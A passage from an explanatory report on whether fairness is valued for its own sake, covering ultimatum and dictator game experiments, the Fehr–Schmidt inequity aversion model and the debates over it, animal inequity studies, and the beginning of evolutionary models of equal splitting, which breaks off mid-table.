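# Intrinsic fairness preferences in evolved and artificial agents

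## What does it mean to value fairness for its own sake?

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment for two people. The proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer offers 2 units out of 10 to a stranger he will never meet again, and nobody else will learn what either of them did. Accepting would make the responder 2 units richer, yet many people refuse offers like this. Economists, psychologists, biologists and philosophers have argued about the reason since Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiments in 1982.

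The responder may have an intrinsic fairness preference, meaning that she values a fair division for itself and will give something up for it even when she gains nothing else by doing so. Or her fairness may be instrumental, meaning that she holds out for fair treatment because doing so usually brings her something else, such as a reputation as someone it is unwise to cheat. Either explanation could apply to any agent that divides gains with another, whether a person, a monkey or an AI system. "Fairness" here concerns only such divisions, whereas computer scientists often use the word for the absence of bias in automated decisions about people, such as lending decisions.

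### Three games and their selfish solutions

In economics, a selfish player cares only about her own material payoff (the money or other resource she ends up with). To work out what such players will do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium. Torsell defines this in *Egalitarianism and Evolution* as an assignment of one strategy to each player such that no player could get strictly more by changing only her own strategy.

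The ultimatum game has many Nash equilibria, including an even split. If the players are dividing 10 and the responder's strategy is to reject anything below 5, a proposer who expects this does best by offering exactly 5. The responder then never has to reject an offer, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But this equilibrium depends on a threat that is not credible if the responder is selfish. If the proposer offered 2 anyway, she would accept it, because rejecting it would leave her with nothing.

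Game theorists therefore often apply a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires each strategy to be the best one from every point in the game where a player might have to act. If money is infinitely divisible, the only outcome that passes is for the proposer to offer zero and the responder, who is indifferent, to accept. Any positive offer fails because the proposer could have offered slightly less and the responder would still have accepted. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), add that if money has a smallest unit, there is a second solution, in which the proposer offers that one unit. So selfish players dividing ten units in whole units end at 10–0 or 9–1.

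The dictator game removes the responder's veto, so one player divides the sum and the other must accept the division. A selfish dictator keeps everything, because the other player cannot threaten to reject the offer.

In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously demand shares of a total. If the demands fit within the total, each player gets what they demanded. If not, each gets what they would have had without a bargain, known as the disagreement point, which is nothing in the simplest version. The game is named after the mathematician John Nash, who made it respectable to analyse bargaining this way. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived a solution to bargaining partly by modelling the negotiation itself as a non-cooperative game.

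Selfishness does little to determine what players demand in this game, because no demand is best whatever the other player does. *Why the need for a Bargaining Solution?* (2010) gives an example with 100 dollars at stake, in which the best reply to a demand of 50 is 50 and the best reply to a demand of 75 is 25. Every pair of demands that exactly uses up the total is therefore a Nash equilibrium, including 80–20 as well as 50–50. Both players demanding everything is also an equilibrium, though a wasteful one, because neither can do better by changing their demand alone. Torsell studies a version with only three possible demands (a quarter, a half or three quarters of the total), and for selfish players it has three equilibria, the even split and the two lopsided ones. Two purely selfish players can therefore divide equally without either making a mistake. This report later discusses several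 rival views on which rule should be used to choose among the equilibria.

### Behaviour, norms and preferences

Fair behaviour consists only of acts, such as offering half, demanding half or rejecting a fifth, and is a poor guide to motive. A selfish proposer who expects responders to reject low offers will make a decent one only to avoid getting nothing.

People less often notice the opposite error, which is to assume that someone who behaves selfishly doesn't value fairness. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a market in which several proposers bid for the agreement of one responder, who can only accept or reject the highest offer. They prove that at least two proposers will offer her the entire sum, however much everyone dislikes inequality. No proposer can prevent an unequal result, because another will outbid him, so even one who cares strongly about fairness tries to make the inequality favour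 himself. An observer who saw only this market would conclude that nobody in it valued fairness, even though all of them might.

A fairness norm is a fact about a group. One approach in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* treats norms as clusters of self-fulfilling expectations, which last because people prefer to conform if they believe others will too. Researchers can measure a norm by asking people about it. In an experiment in *Enforcement of Fairness Norms by Punishment*, participants marked which divisions of 10 euros they thought fair, and then which ones they expected most other participants to think fair. More than 89 per cent rated the even split as fair to both sides. This is good evidence of a shared standard, but not that anyone would give up money for it, since the answers cost participants nothing.

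An intrinsic fairness preference belongs to an individual and does not depend on what others expect. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso warn against conflating social preferences with norms, because social preferences are generally stable dispositions towards some fixed principle of conduct, while norms vary with the group and the context. If people's expectations of each other change but the payoffs stay the same, behaviour should change if it rests on a norm but not if it rests on an unconditional preference.

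Researchers disagree about whether norms alone can explain behavior in the ultimatum game. *Fairness and Social Norms* (2022), a reply to Cristina Bicchieri's book *The Grammar of Society*, accepts much of her theory of norms but argues that it cannot account for the experimental results without a separate theory of fairness. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, the economist Ken Binmore sees a fairness norm as the device by which a society selects one equilibrium when several are stable and efficient. This account fits the Nash demand game rather well and doesn't require anyone to care about equality. It explains less easily why a lone responder in the ultimatum game would refuse an offer of 2 units, because a selfish responder would not refuse it in any credible equilibrium.

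### What would count as evidence

To show that a preference is intrinsic, an experimenter has to rule out instrumental reasons for acting on it. The agent must give up something she values. She must be anonymous to any audience, or she might be acting to build a reputation. The encounter must not repeat, or she might refuse an offer today to get a better one tomorrow. Her sacrifice must not bring any other later gain, such as a better partner in the next round. She also has to understand all this, since a person who wrongly believes that someone is watching may still be acting to influence what the watcher thinks of her.

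A rejection in a one-shot, anonymous ultimatum game meets these conditions, but a generous offer does not, because the proposer may fear rejection. A gift in an anonymous dictator game is better evidence, since the recipient cannot reject it. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) reviews evidence from public goods games, in which members of a group choose how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. A non-negligible fraction of participants pay to reduce the earnings of those who contributed too little, even when the design rules out any long-run advantage from doing so.

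This kind of evidence rules out a calculated gain, but it does not by itself establish that the agent values fairness. She may be carrying over a habit from ordinary life, where most encounters do repeat. She may instead have a general moral preference for doing the right thing, a possibility Capraro (2018) raises in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*. Researchers had studied this preference in the dictator game and elsewhere but had largely neglected it in the ultimatum game. Or she may object to the proposer's intention more than to the division. A 1995 experiment by Blount, which Fehr and Schmidt discuss, separates objections to the intention from objections to the division. In one condition the proposer chose the offer. In the other a random device chose it, and the responder knew that the proposer was not to blame, so a refusal could only be an objection to the outcome.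 Some responders refused unequal offers in both conditions, though they required significantly more when a person had made the choice.

"Intrinsic" also describes what an agent values, regardless of how it came to value it. Torsell's model therefore separates the material payoff, on which natural selection or social learning acts, from the subjective utility, which guides the agent's choices. A dislike of unequal divisions might have spread because it gave agents who had it higher material payoffs on average, and the responder who refuses 2 units might still be thinking only of the division. Calling such a preference "really" selfish confuses material payoff with subjective utility.

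### The Fehr–Schmidt function

Fehr and Schmidt gave the preference a precise form, which most later work either uses or attacks. They call it inequity aversion. For two players, where x₁ is one's own material payoff and x₂ the other player's, utility is

U₁ = x₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The first term is ordinary self-interest. The second is the loss from being behind, which is zero when the player is not behind. The third is the loss from being ahead. Alpha (α) and beta (β) measure how much the player dislikes each gap, and both are zero for a selfish player. If a player's own payoff is fixed, their utility is highest when the other player gets the same amount.

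Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that 0 ≤ β < 1. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a unit and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, he would be willing to throw a unit away just to reduce his lead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up one unit if doing so takes (1 + α)/α units from the other player, so at α = 4 she will give up 1 unit to take away 1.25.

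The lowest acceptable offer follows in a few lines. Set the total at 1 and let s be the responder's share, with s below one half. If she accepts, she has s, the proposer has 1 − s, and she is behind by 1 − 2s. Her utility is

s − α(1 − 2s)

If she rejects, both have nothing, there is no gap, and her utility is 0. So she accepts when s is at least α(1 − 2s). Collecting the terms in s gives s(1 + 2α) ≥ α, and hence

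s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

The threshold is 0.5/2, or one quarter, when α = 0.5, and one third when α = 1. As α increases, the threshold rises more and more slowly toward one half without reaching it, so no responder of this type refuses an even split. She also accepts any share above half. She may dislike being ahead, but with β below 1 she does not dislike it enough to destroy the whole sum.

For the offer of 2 out of 10, the numbers come out as follows.

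| α | Lowest acceptable share | Out of 10 units | Utility of accepting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1/5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 2.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3.33 | −4 |
| 4 | 4/9 | 4.44 | −22 |

A responder refuses if her α is above one third, which is a fairly mild aversion. Refusing costs her 2 and the proposer 8, so she only needs to be willing to give up 1 unit to remove 4 of his. Her aversion also makes her threat to reject low offers credible, because she would rather both get nothing than accept one.

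The same thresholds can lead a selfish proposer to behave decently. In a rough calibration, Fehr and Schmidt suppose that 30 per cent of responders have α = 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1, and 10 per cent have 4. If the sum is 10 units, offering nothing earns the proposer 3 on average, offering one quarter earns 4.5, one third earns 6, and four ninths earns about 5.6. A proposer with no concern for fairness therefore does best by offering one third.

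Fehr and Schmidt chose their distribution of parameters because it matches ultimatum game results, so that match doesn't independently support the model. The model has to be tested on other games, and they call their own first attempt at this "rather crude". Selfishness is the special case in which both parameters are zero, so the full model always fits a given set of data at least as well as the selfish one. In the dictator game, the function predicts that people give either half (if β is above 0.5) or nothing, but many give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt address this by letting the dislike of being ahead grow nonlinearly. Torsell reports significant disagreement among scholars about how much fair behaviour inequity aversion explains.

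Fehr and Schmidt leave open why α and β are positive. A person who wants to punish bad intentions will often choose exactly as if she disliked the inequality. An estimate of α therefore summarises people's choices without identifying their motive, which needs separate evidence such as Blount's experiment with a random device.

### Equal shares, equity, altruism and spite

The function needs a standard of fairness, and Fehr and Schmidt use equal payoffs because participants enter the laboratory as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. This is symmetric fairness, which requires that two agents receive equal shares when swapping their names would change nothing relevant. Although the standard treats both agents alike, the inequity-averse agent minds her own disadvantage more than her advantage, and in larger groups she does not mind gaps between other people at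 all.

Equity is division in proportion to contribution. If the proposer had worked four hours to produce the 10 units and the responder one hour, equity would give them 8 and 2, and the offer that looked insulting at the start would be fair. Equity and equality agree only when contributions are equal, and theorists have mostly studied that special case. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* lists models that explain fairness by empathy, spite, random drift, spatial structure or alternating offers. It objects that all of them equate fairness with equality, so nobody knows whether they can explain proportional division.

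An altruist puts a positive weight on the other player's payoff, regardless of who is ahead. She may give money away in a dictator game, but she will never reject an offer, because rejection hurts both players. The chapter *Distribution*, from an online text on behavioural economics, concludes that a rejection requires a negative weight on somebody's outcome. Fehr and Schmidt devise a market game that would distinguish inequity-averse players from altruists. Proposers make competing offers, the responder picks one, and the chosen proposer may then withdraw, which destroys the whole gain. Selfish and altruistic proposers never withdraw, but an inequity-averse proposer might if he has promised away too much.

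Spite is harder to distinguish from inequity aversion, because a spiteful player puts negative weight on the other player's payoff and so also rejects low offers. A spiteful responder who values her own payoff minus half of the proposer's rejects any share below one third, exactly as the inequity-averse responder with α = 1 does. For a player who is behind, the Fehr–Schmidt function reduces to (1 + α) times her own payoff minus α times the other's, which has the form of a spiteful utility function, so the two motives cannot be distinguished by rejections of low offers, however many are observed.

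Spiteful and inequity-averse agents behave differently once they are ahead. Suppose an agent has 8, the other player has 2, and she can pay half a unit to destroy those 2. A spiteful agent pays, but an inequity-averse agent does not, because paying would cost her money and widen the gap. In a dictator game, the spiteful agent keeps everything, while an inequity-averse agent with β above 0.5 shares equally. Any claim that someone values fairness therefore depends largely on β. An agent with a high α and a β of zero resents being behind but doesn't mind being ahead, so "envy" would describe her motive at least as well as "fairness". *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* (2017) cites experiments of this sort, which compared people's readiness to reject unfair offers with their prosocial behaviour in other games. The results suggested spite as a second possible motive for rejection.

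## Do humans and other animals object to unfairness itself?

A responder in the ultimatum game who turns down 2 units out of 10 may dislike the inequality, resent the proposer for choosing it, enjoy hurting him, or be doing what works for her in ordinary life. Experimenters try to separate these explanations by changing one feature of the game at a time and checking whether responders still refuse.

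### The standard games

*Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of three decades of research, reports that responders in the ordinary one-shot, anonymous ultimatum game end up with about 40 per cent of the sum on average. Many responders turn down uneven offers, a pattern experimenters have replicated dozens of times in societies across the world. Dictators, whose recipients cannot refuse, give away about 20 per cent on average. *Blaming the Messenger* (Eckel and Gintis, 2009) reports that they still give about 15 per cent when the experimenter increases the social distance between the players.

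Average offers drop from 40 to 20 per cent when the recipient cannot refuse, which suggests that about half of what proposers offer is instrumental, meant to avoid refusal. This estimate is crude because the two averages come from different people in different laboratories.

### The offer or the person behind it

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, measured the effect of the random device by asking responders for the smallest share of $10 they would accept. Their average minimum was about $2.90 when the proposer chose the division and about $1.20 when it was chosen at random, so more than half of what they demanded depended on the proposer being responsible for the division.

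Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 responders who received some offers from people and some from a computer. Participants rejected unequal offers more often when they came from people, but they also rejected many of the computer's offers. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* points out that no human partner would have received the better deal from the computer's offers. With Blount's random device, another person still collected the larger share. Inequity aversion towards another person therefore cannot explain why participants refused the computer's offers. Some of those refusals may be habit, and some may be disappointment at seeing a large sum and getting a small part of it. Such disappointment is also the main rival explanation of the animal results.

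Other experiments have produced different results on how much a human proposer matters. In *Money talks*, a brain-imaging experiment, 28 participants rejected 34 per cent of offers from humans and 18 per cent of offers from computers, counting fair and unfair offers together. But *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* reports almost no difference, with responders accepting 52 per cent of human offers and 53 per cent of computer offers. That game added a third player who received a share but had no say. Perhaps the third player gave responders a person to compare themselves with, even when a computer had made the offer.

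Experimenters can also vary blame by keeping a human proposer and changing what else he could have offered. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports four small ultimatum games with 90 participants. The proposer could always keep 8 and offer 2, but the alternative differed in each game.

| The proposer's alternative (his share first) | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
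|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

The Fehr–Schmidt function predicts the same rejection rate in every row, because accepting always leads to 8–2 and rejecting always leaves both players with nothing. But people were about five times as likely to reject 8–2 when the proposer could have offered an even split as when his only alternative was to take everything. Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn (2012), in *There's Something about a Fair Split*, combined the two methods and found that responders rejected an unfair offer more often when the proposer had chosen it over a fair one than when a computer had made the choice for him.

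These experiments point to a motive economists call reciprocity, which is repaying kind acts with kindness and hostile acts with harm. It is still an objection to unfairness, because the responder has to regard 8–2 as worse treatment than 5–5 before she can resent the choice. But she cares more about being treated fairly than about equal outcomes. Theorists don't yet have a reliable formula for reciprocity. *Reciprocity Models Revisited* (Hinz and Nicklisch, 2015) tested the two best-established models in twelve small ultimatum games with nearly 500 people, whose behaviour differed greatly from the predictions.

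The 18 per cent who refused when the proposer had no choice are the most likely to dislike the outcome itself, but spite would also explain their refusals.

Two further variations show that responders usually refuse only if this will change what the proposer gets, and that they care how the offer compares with his share. Eckel and Gintis describe an experiment by Bolton and Zwick (1995) in which a refusal cost the responder her share but let the proposer keep his. Responders then rarely refused, though someone who rejected small shares out of pride or disappointment would presumably have kept doing so. Rejections also fell in an experiment by Croson (1996) in which only the proposer knew how much there was to divide.

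### Raising the price of a refusal

People are still prepared to refuse low offers when the stakes are much larger, which suggests that they don't refuse merely because the sums are trivial. Munier and Zaharia (2003), whose results Eckel and Gintis summarise, had people in France and Romania play five games for about 7 dollars and five for fifty times as much. At the higher stakes, the smallest share responders would accept fell a little, from 34–35 per cent to 28–30 per cent in France and from 16–20 per cent to 11–15 per cent in Romania, where wages were about a tenth of the French level. Responders were therefore prepared to turn down more than thirty times as much money as at the lower stakes.

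Slonim and Roth (1998) likewise found only a small decline in rejections in Slovakia when stakes were about ten days' wages, and the decline appeared only after people had played repeatedly with new partners. The effect was larger in *Money talks*, where participants rejected 56 per cent of unfair offers at low stakes and 38 per cent at high stakes. Fehr and Charness report that many kinds of unselfish behaviour persist in experiments with stakes of up to 10,000 dollars.

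In high-stakes experiments, cautious proposers make few low offers, so there are few chances to see a refusal. To get more low offers, Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, worded the instructions so that proposers in Indian villages would offer less. When they also raised the stakes to the equivalent of months of wages, rejection rates approached zero.

That result counts against the exact form of the Fehr–Schmidt function, in which the lowest acceptable share doesn't depend on the size of the sum, but it doesn't show that people have no intrinsic fairness preference. Someone may value a fair division enough to give up a day's pay for it, but not a season's. Andreoni and Miller (2002) found a similar sensitivity to price in dictator games where the experimenter taxed or subsidised gifts. According to Eckel and Gintis, the dictators' choices satisfied the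 consistency conditions that economists use to decide whether someone is acting on stable preferences.

### Differences between societies and between twins

Until the late 1990s, most participants were students in industrial countries. Henrich and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, ran the games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average ultimatum offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The selfish prediction failed in every society, but in different ways. Machiguenga responders accepted nearly all of the low offers they received. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half, apparently because accepting a large gift there obligates the receiver.

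An inequity-averse responder of the Fehr–Schmidt type would never refuse an offer of more than half, so at least some of these people were following a local norm. Henrich and colleagues also found that offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where everyday work depended more on cooperation. Eckel and colleagues (2008) found differences on a smaller scale, with average offers ranging from 36 to 47 per cent and average minimum acceptable offers from 25 to 50 per cent across eleven villages in rural Mexico.

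Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked, two economists who have criticised much of this literature, attribute the results from small-scale societies to inexperienced participants. Eckel and Gintis answer that nobody could play without showing that they understood the game, and that a second large study replicated the findings. The variation between societies seems real, and it limits what anyone can claim about human nature. People in many societies will give up money to refuse some offers, but which offers they refuse depends heavily on where they live.

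People within a single society also differ, and part of the difference is genetic. Wallace and colleagues (2007), in *Heritability of Ultimatum Game Responder Behavior*, had Swedish twins play the ultimatum game for real money. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so if identical twins behave more alike than fraternal twins, genes probably contribute. They estimated that genes accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in rejection behaviour, while the twins' shared home accounted for rather little.

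Heritability measures how far genes account for the differences between people, not for what they have in common, so this result is not evidence that fairness evolved, though people sometimes cite it that way. If everyone had inherited exactly the same aversion to low offers, its heritability would be zero. The twin comparison also can't show what the genes affect, which could be a taste for equality or a quick temper.

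### Habits from repeated life

Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006), in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, explain refusals without assuming that people have much of a taste for fairness. They think newcomers to a laboratory game aren't maximising anything. The way the experimenter presents the game reminds newcomers of a familiar situation, and they follow the social norm that goes with it. These norms evolved to coordinate people in repeated everyday dealings, where refusing a bad offer can benefit the person who refuses.

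On this view people should drop the habit as they learn that it doesn't benefit them. They do in many games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics* and their later rejoinder, rely on experiments in which somewhat less than half of newcomers defect, but around 90 per cent do after about ten trials.

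Refusals in the ultimatum game do not fade like this. Binmore and Swierzbinski argue that this is because the game has so many Nash equilibria that a population is likely to start near one and has little reason to move. Their computer simulation of players dividing 40 dollars begins near an equilibrium where the proposer keeps 7 and offers 33, an absurd norm for selfish players. The population took some 5,000 rounds to move significantly, whereas a laboratory session usually lasts about ten. It eventually settled near 30 for the proposer and 10 for the responder.

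Eckel and Gintis reply that appealing to Nash equilibrium doesn't help, because people reject positive offers, which selfish players in equilibrium never do. This reply is strong against the claim that responders are selfish players in equilibrium, but weaker against the claim that they are still learning. Even so, it is hard to see why a responder would need 5,000 rounds to learn, since she only has to see that 2 is more than 0, which she can do in the first round without predicting anyone's behaviour.

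Binmore and Swierzbinski also report an experiment in which pairs bargained by alternating offers, and each delay made the eventual agreement worth less. Standard theory predicted a division of either 4–4 or 8–2, depending on which player lost more from delay. Participants first practised against a computer that steered them towards one of the two outcomes. Those who had practised on 8–2 moved steadily to 4–4 when theory predicted it, but those who had practised on 4–4 hardly moved towards 8–2 when theory predicted that. Binmore and Swierzbinski conclude that some people are slow to give up an outcome they regard as fair. However, 16 games are too few to distinguish slow learning from a mild preference for equality.

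The experiments on blame don't settle the matter either. In ordinary life it makes sense to punish people who could have treated you better and to excuse those who could not, so a habit formed there would also respond to intentions. The habit theory explains less well why people who understand the game still refuse, even though they adjust their refusals to what refusing costs them.

### The quarrel over the Fehr–Schmidt model

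Critics have also questioned the evidence for inequity aversion as a precise theory. Shaked (2005) first did so in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, a pamphlet he emailed to more than 300 game theorists. Binmore and Shaked later used the theory as a case study of lax standards in experimental economics. Among other things, they accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the theory's parameters when new data required it.

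Three later papers on employment contracts did change the parameters. They replaced the 1999 paper's four types with two, doubling the selfish share to 60 per cent and giving the other 40 per cent α = 2 and β = 0.6. In *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) reply that they used the same two types in all three papers, and that solving such complicated games with four types would have been very tedious.

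This is a reasonable defence, but the simplification changes the model's predictions for the game that Fehr and Schmidt used to choose the original numbers. A responder with α = 2 accepts no less than two fifths. So under the later assumptions, a selfish proposer with 10 units can offer 4 and keep 6 for certain, or offer nothing and have a 60 per cent chance of keeping all 10. Both options earn him 6 on average. Under the 1999 assumptions, he does clearly better by offering a third.

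Binmore and Shaked also argued that the model fits the contract experiments badly. In one experiment, employers could pay a voluntary bonus after seeing how hard the worker had tried. The model predicted an average effort of 5.4 and an average wage of 15.0, close to the observed 5.2 and 15.0. But employers paid an average bonus of 10.4, about two thirds more than the predicted 6.2. The bonus matters most because it came last, when the employer had nothing left to gain by paying it. Many employers also paid something between nothing and the amount that would have equalised payoffs, and some were inconsistent from round to round. Fehr and Schmidt say that they did not design these experiments to test the theory, and they do not count the results as evidence that inequity aversion exists.

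Defenders of inequity aversion have a good objection to explanations based on social norms. Unless such an explanation specifies in advance which norm an experiment will trigger, it can account for any result afterwards by naming a suitable norm. Inequity aversion at least makes predictions that can fail. It also explains why people with social preferences (preferences that take other people's payoffs into account) can look selfish in both public goods games and competitive markets. When a few selfish players refuse to contribute to the common pot, players who dislike being exploited stop contributing too, so cooperation can collapse even though most people would have liked it to continue.

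By the end, the two sides disagreed less about whether such preferences exist than their tone suggests. In the rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked call social preferences and social norms real phenomena that economists have neglected for too long. Fehr and Schmidt concede that reciprocity and a wish to increase the group's total earnings also drive behaviour. Fehr and Charness review the larger literature published since and conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference. Fehr is a party to the dispute, so their review is not neutral, but it covers much more than his own model.

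### Monkeys, chimpanzees and disappointment

*Monkeys Reject Unequal Pay* (Brosnan and de Waal, 2003) reports the best-known animal experiment. Two capuchin monkeys in adjacent cages each exchanged a token with an experimenter for food. They traded willingly when both received cucumber, but when one received a grape for the same task, the other often refused to hand over the token or rejected the cucumber, and sometimes threw it at the experimenter. The study had five subjects, all female.

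A capuchin's refusal of cucumber looks like a human's refusal of a low offer, but it has a different effect. When a responder in the ultimatum game refuses, the proposer also gets nothing, which closes the gap between them. The capuchin's partner keeps the grape whatever she does, so refusing the cucumber widens the gap. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review, makes the same point about animal studies generally.

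Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, an inequity-averse monkey would eat the cucumber. If the cucumber is worth c, the grape is worth g, and α measures how much she minds being behind, accepting gives her c − α(g − c) and refusing gives her −αg. Accepting is better by c(1 + α), which is positive however much she minds being behind. Humans mostly accepted unequal offers in Bolton and Zwick's version of the ultimatum game, where the proposer kept his share even if the responder refused. The capuchins' refusals would therefore have to be a protest directed at the experimenter, or something simpler.

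The simpler possibility is that the monkey is disappointed, because seeing a grape may make cucumber less attractive, whoever gets the grape. To test this, experimenters put the grape in an empty cage, or show it to both animals and then give both cucumber. If the monkey is comparing herself with her partner, she should refuse cucumber more often when the partner receives the grape than in either of these controls.

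*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combines the original data from 23 studies of this kind, covering 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. It estimates how much each condition raised the odds of a refusal, allowing the effect to differ between species, studies and individuals.

| Comparison | Animals | Coefficient (95% interval) | Change in odds of refusal |
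|---|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 302 | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | +29% |
| Better food displayed, against not displayed | 302 | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | +67% |
| Better food given to partner, against only displayed | 244 | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 0% |

The bottom row is the most informative because both of its conditions involve disappointment but only one involves inequality. On average, giving the better food to a partner had no effect beyond that of disappointment. Ritov and colleagues planned only the top row's comparison before collecting the data, so the other two are exploratory. They also report that social comparison does have an effect beyond disappointment in equivalent procedures with humans.

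The interval in the bottom row includes an increase of about 40 per cent in the odds, so a moderate effect remains possible. For capuchins alone, the estimated increase was 39 per cent, but this is based on only 30 monkeys, and the interval runs from a small decrease to more than a doubling. For chimpanzees, the estimate was slightly negative. Earlier chimpanzee results were hard to reconcile, since one study reported inequity aversion only in males and another only in females.

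Ritov and colleagues left out seven eligible studies because they did not obtain the data, but only one of those had reported inequity aversion. Their exclusion of all the dog studies, which often report inequity aversion, is a more serious gap. They excluded them because those studies count how many times a dog obeys a command before it stops. They also left out tasks in which animals work together for food, where a concern for fair division would be most useful.

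Studies in which chimpanzees played something closer to the real ultimatum game seem to have conflicting results. In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) had chimpanzees divide ten raisins, using the same four choices that Falk and colleagues had given people. The proposer pulled one of two trays part of the way, and the responder could pull it the rest of the way or leave it. Responders accepted almost every offer that contained any raisins for them, and the proposer's alternative made no clear difference to whether they accepted.

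*Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game* (Proctor et al., 2013) reported that chimpanzees behave like people in the game. Six chimpanzees chose between a token that split the food equally and one that gave the chooser most of it. They chose the equal split more often when the partner had to cooperate by handing in the token than when the partner was passive. But no responder refused. The two experiments found different behavior in proposers but similar behavior in responders. Proposers' fairness would be instrumental if it appears only when they need a partner's consent. Only a responder's refusal could have shown that a chimpanzee would give up food for fairness.

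### Turning down an advantage

Someone who values fairness for its own sake should also dislike getting too much. The usual evidence for this is giving in dictator games, but whether people give depends on what else they can do. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) found that about 70 per cent of dictators gave something in a standard game. When they could also take a dollar from the other player, about a third gave, and when they could take 5 dollars, about a tenth did. A fixed dislike of being ahead cannot explain this drop, because the new option does not change the value of the divisions that were already available. Many people seem to give in the standard game because giving nothing is the meanest option they have.

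Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me*, let dictators take 9 dollars to leave a 10-dollar game. If they left, the recipient got nothing and never learned that there had been a game. About a third left, although they could have stayed and kept all 10 dollars, or kept 9 and given 1 away. When recipients would never learn about the game even if the dictator stayed, only one dictator in 24 left. The people who left wanted to avoid disappointing someone who expected a share, but were content for that person to get nothing.

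These experiments leave some giving unexplained. Many dictators stayed in the game, and List's dictators often took less than they could have. Fehr and Charness find that both inequality aversion and altruism are common in the general population, but a gift alone does not show which of the two motivated it.

Refusing a larger share is clearer evidence, because it leaves both people with less. *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (Blake et al., 2015) tested this with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter divided treats between two children, and one child could either accept the division or reject it and leave both with nothing. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were rejecting divisions that gave them less than the other child. Only children in Canada, Uganda and the United States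 also came to reject divisions that gave them more, and they did so at a later age.

The evidence that people dislike getting less than others is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they dislike getting more. The dislike of getting less appears across societies and persists under anonymity and at fairly high stakes, although anger at the proposer accounts for a good part of it in adults. Spite may account for some of it in children, according to an experiment by McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken described in *Inequity aversion in dogs*. The dislike of getting more appears later and in fewer places, which suggests that children learn it from the people around them. But it is the part of the preference that would make someone offer an even split when she could safely take more.

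## Why do bargaining populations so often settle on equal shares?

When two people play the simplest Nash demand game in a laboratory, dividing a windfall to which neither has a special claim, they nearly always ask for half. Game theory alone doesn't explain this, because demands of 80 and 20 are as much an equilibrium as 50 and 50. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, suggest that players use a norm of justice to pick one equilibrium, and they look for the origin of that norm in populations rather than pairs. If people bargain repeatedly with changing partners, and the demands that earn the most become more common, a whole population can end up demanding half without anyone planning it.

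The players in these models make fixed demands and have no feelings about the result, so the models can explain fair behaviour but not whether selection would also favour a taste for fairness.

### How a demand spreads

Most of this work uses the replicator dynamics, a rule for how the share of a population following each strategy changes from one generation to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the rule as

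p′ = p × W / W̄

where p is the strategy's present share, p′ is its share in the next generation, W is the average payoff of those who follow it, and W̄ is the average payoff of everyone. If a strategy earns a tenth more than the average, its share grows by a tenth. On the biological reading, payoffs are numbers of offspring, who inherit their parent's strategy. On the cultural reading, people copy whoever is doing well. The arithmetic is the same.

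A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, no small group following a different strategy can spread. This is true if every alternative earns less against the established strategy than the established strategy earns against itself. If an alternative earns exactly as much, the established strategy must earn more against that alternative than the alternative earns against itself.

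The philosopher Brian Skyrms applied these ideas to bargaining in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). In his simplest model, players meet at random to divide a cake, and each can demand only 1/3 (modest), 1/2 (fair) or 2/3 (greedy). *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny, 1998) describes and rebuilds this model. The table shows what a player gets from each kind of partner.

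| Player's demand | Modest partner | Fair partner | Greedy partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair (1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
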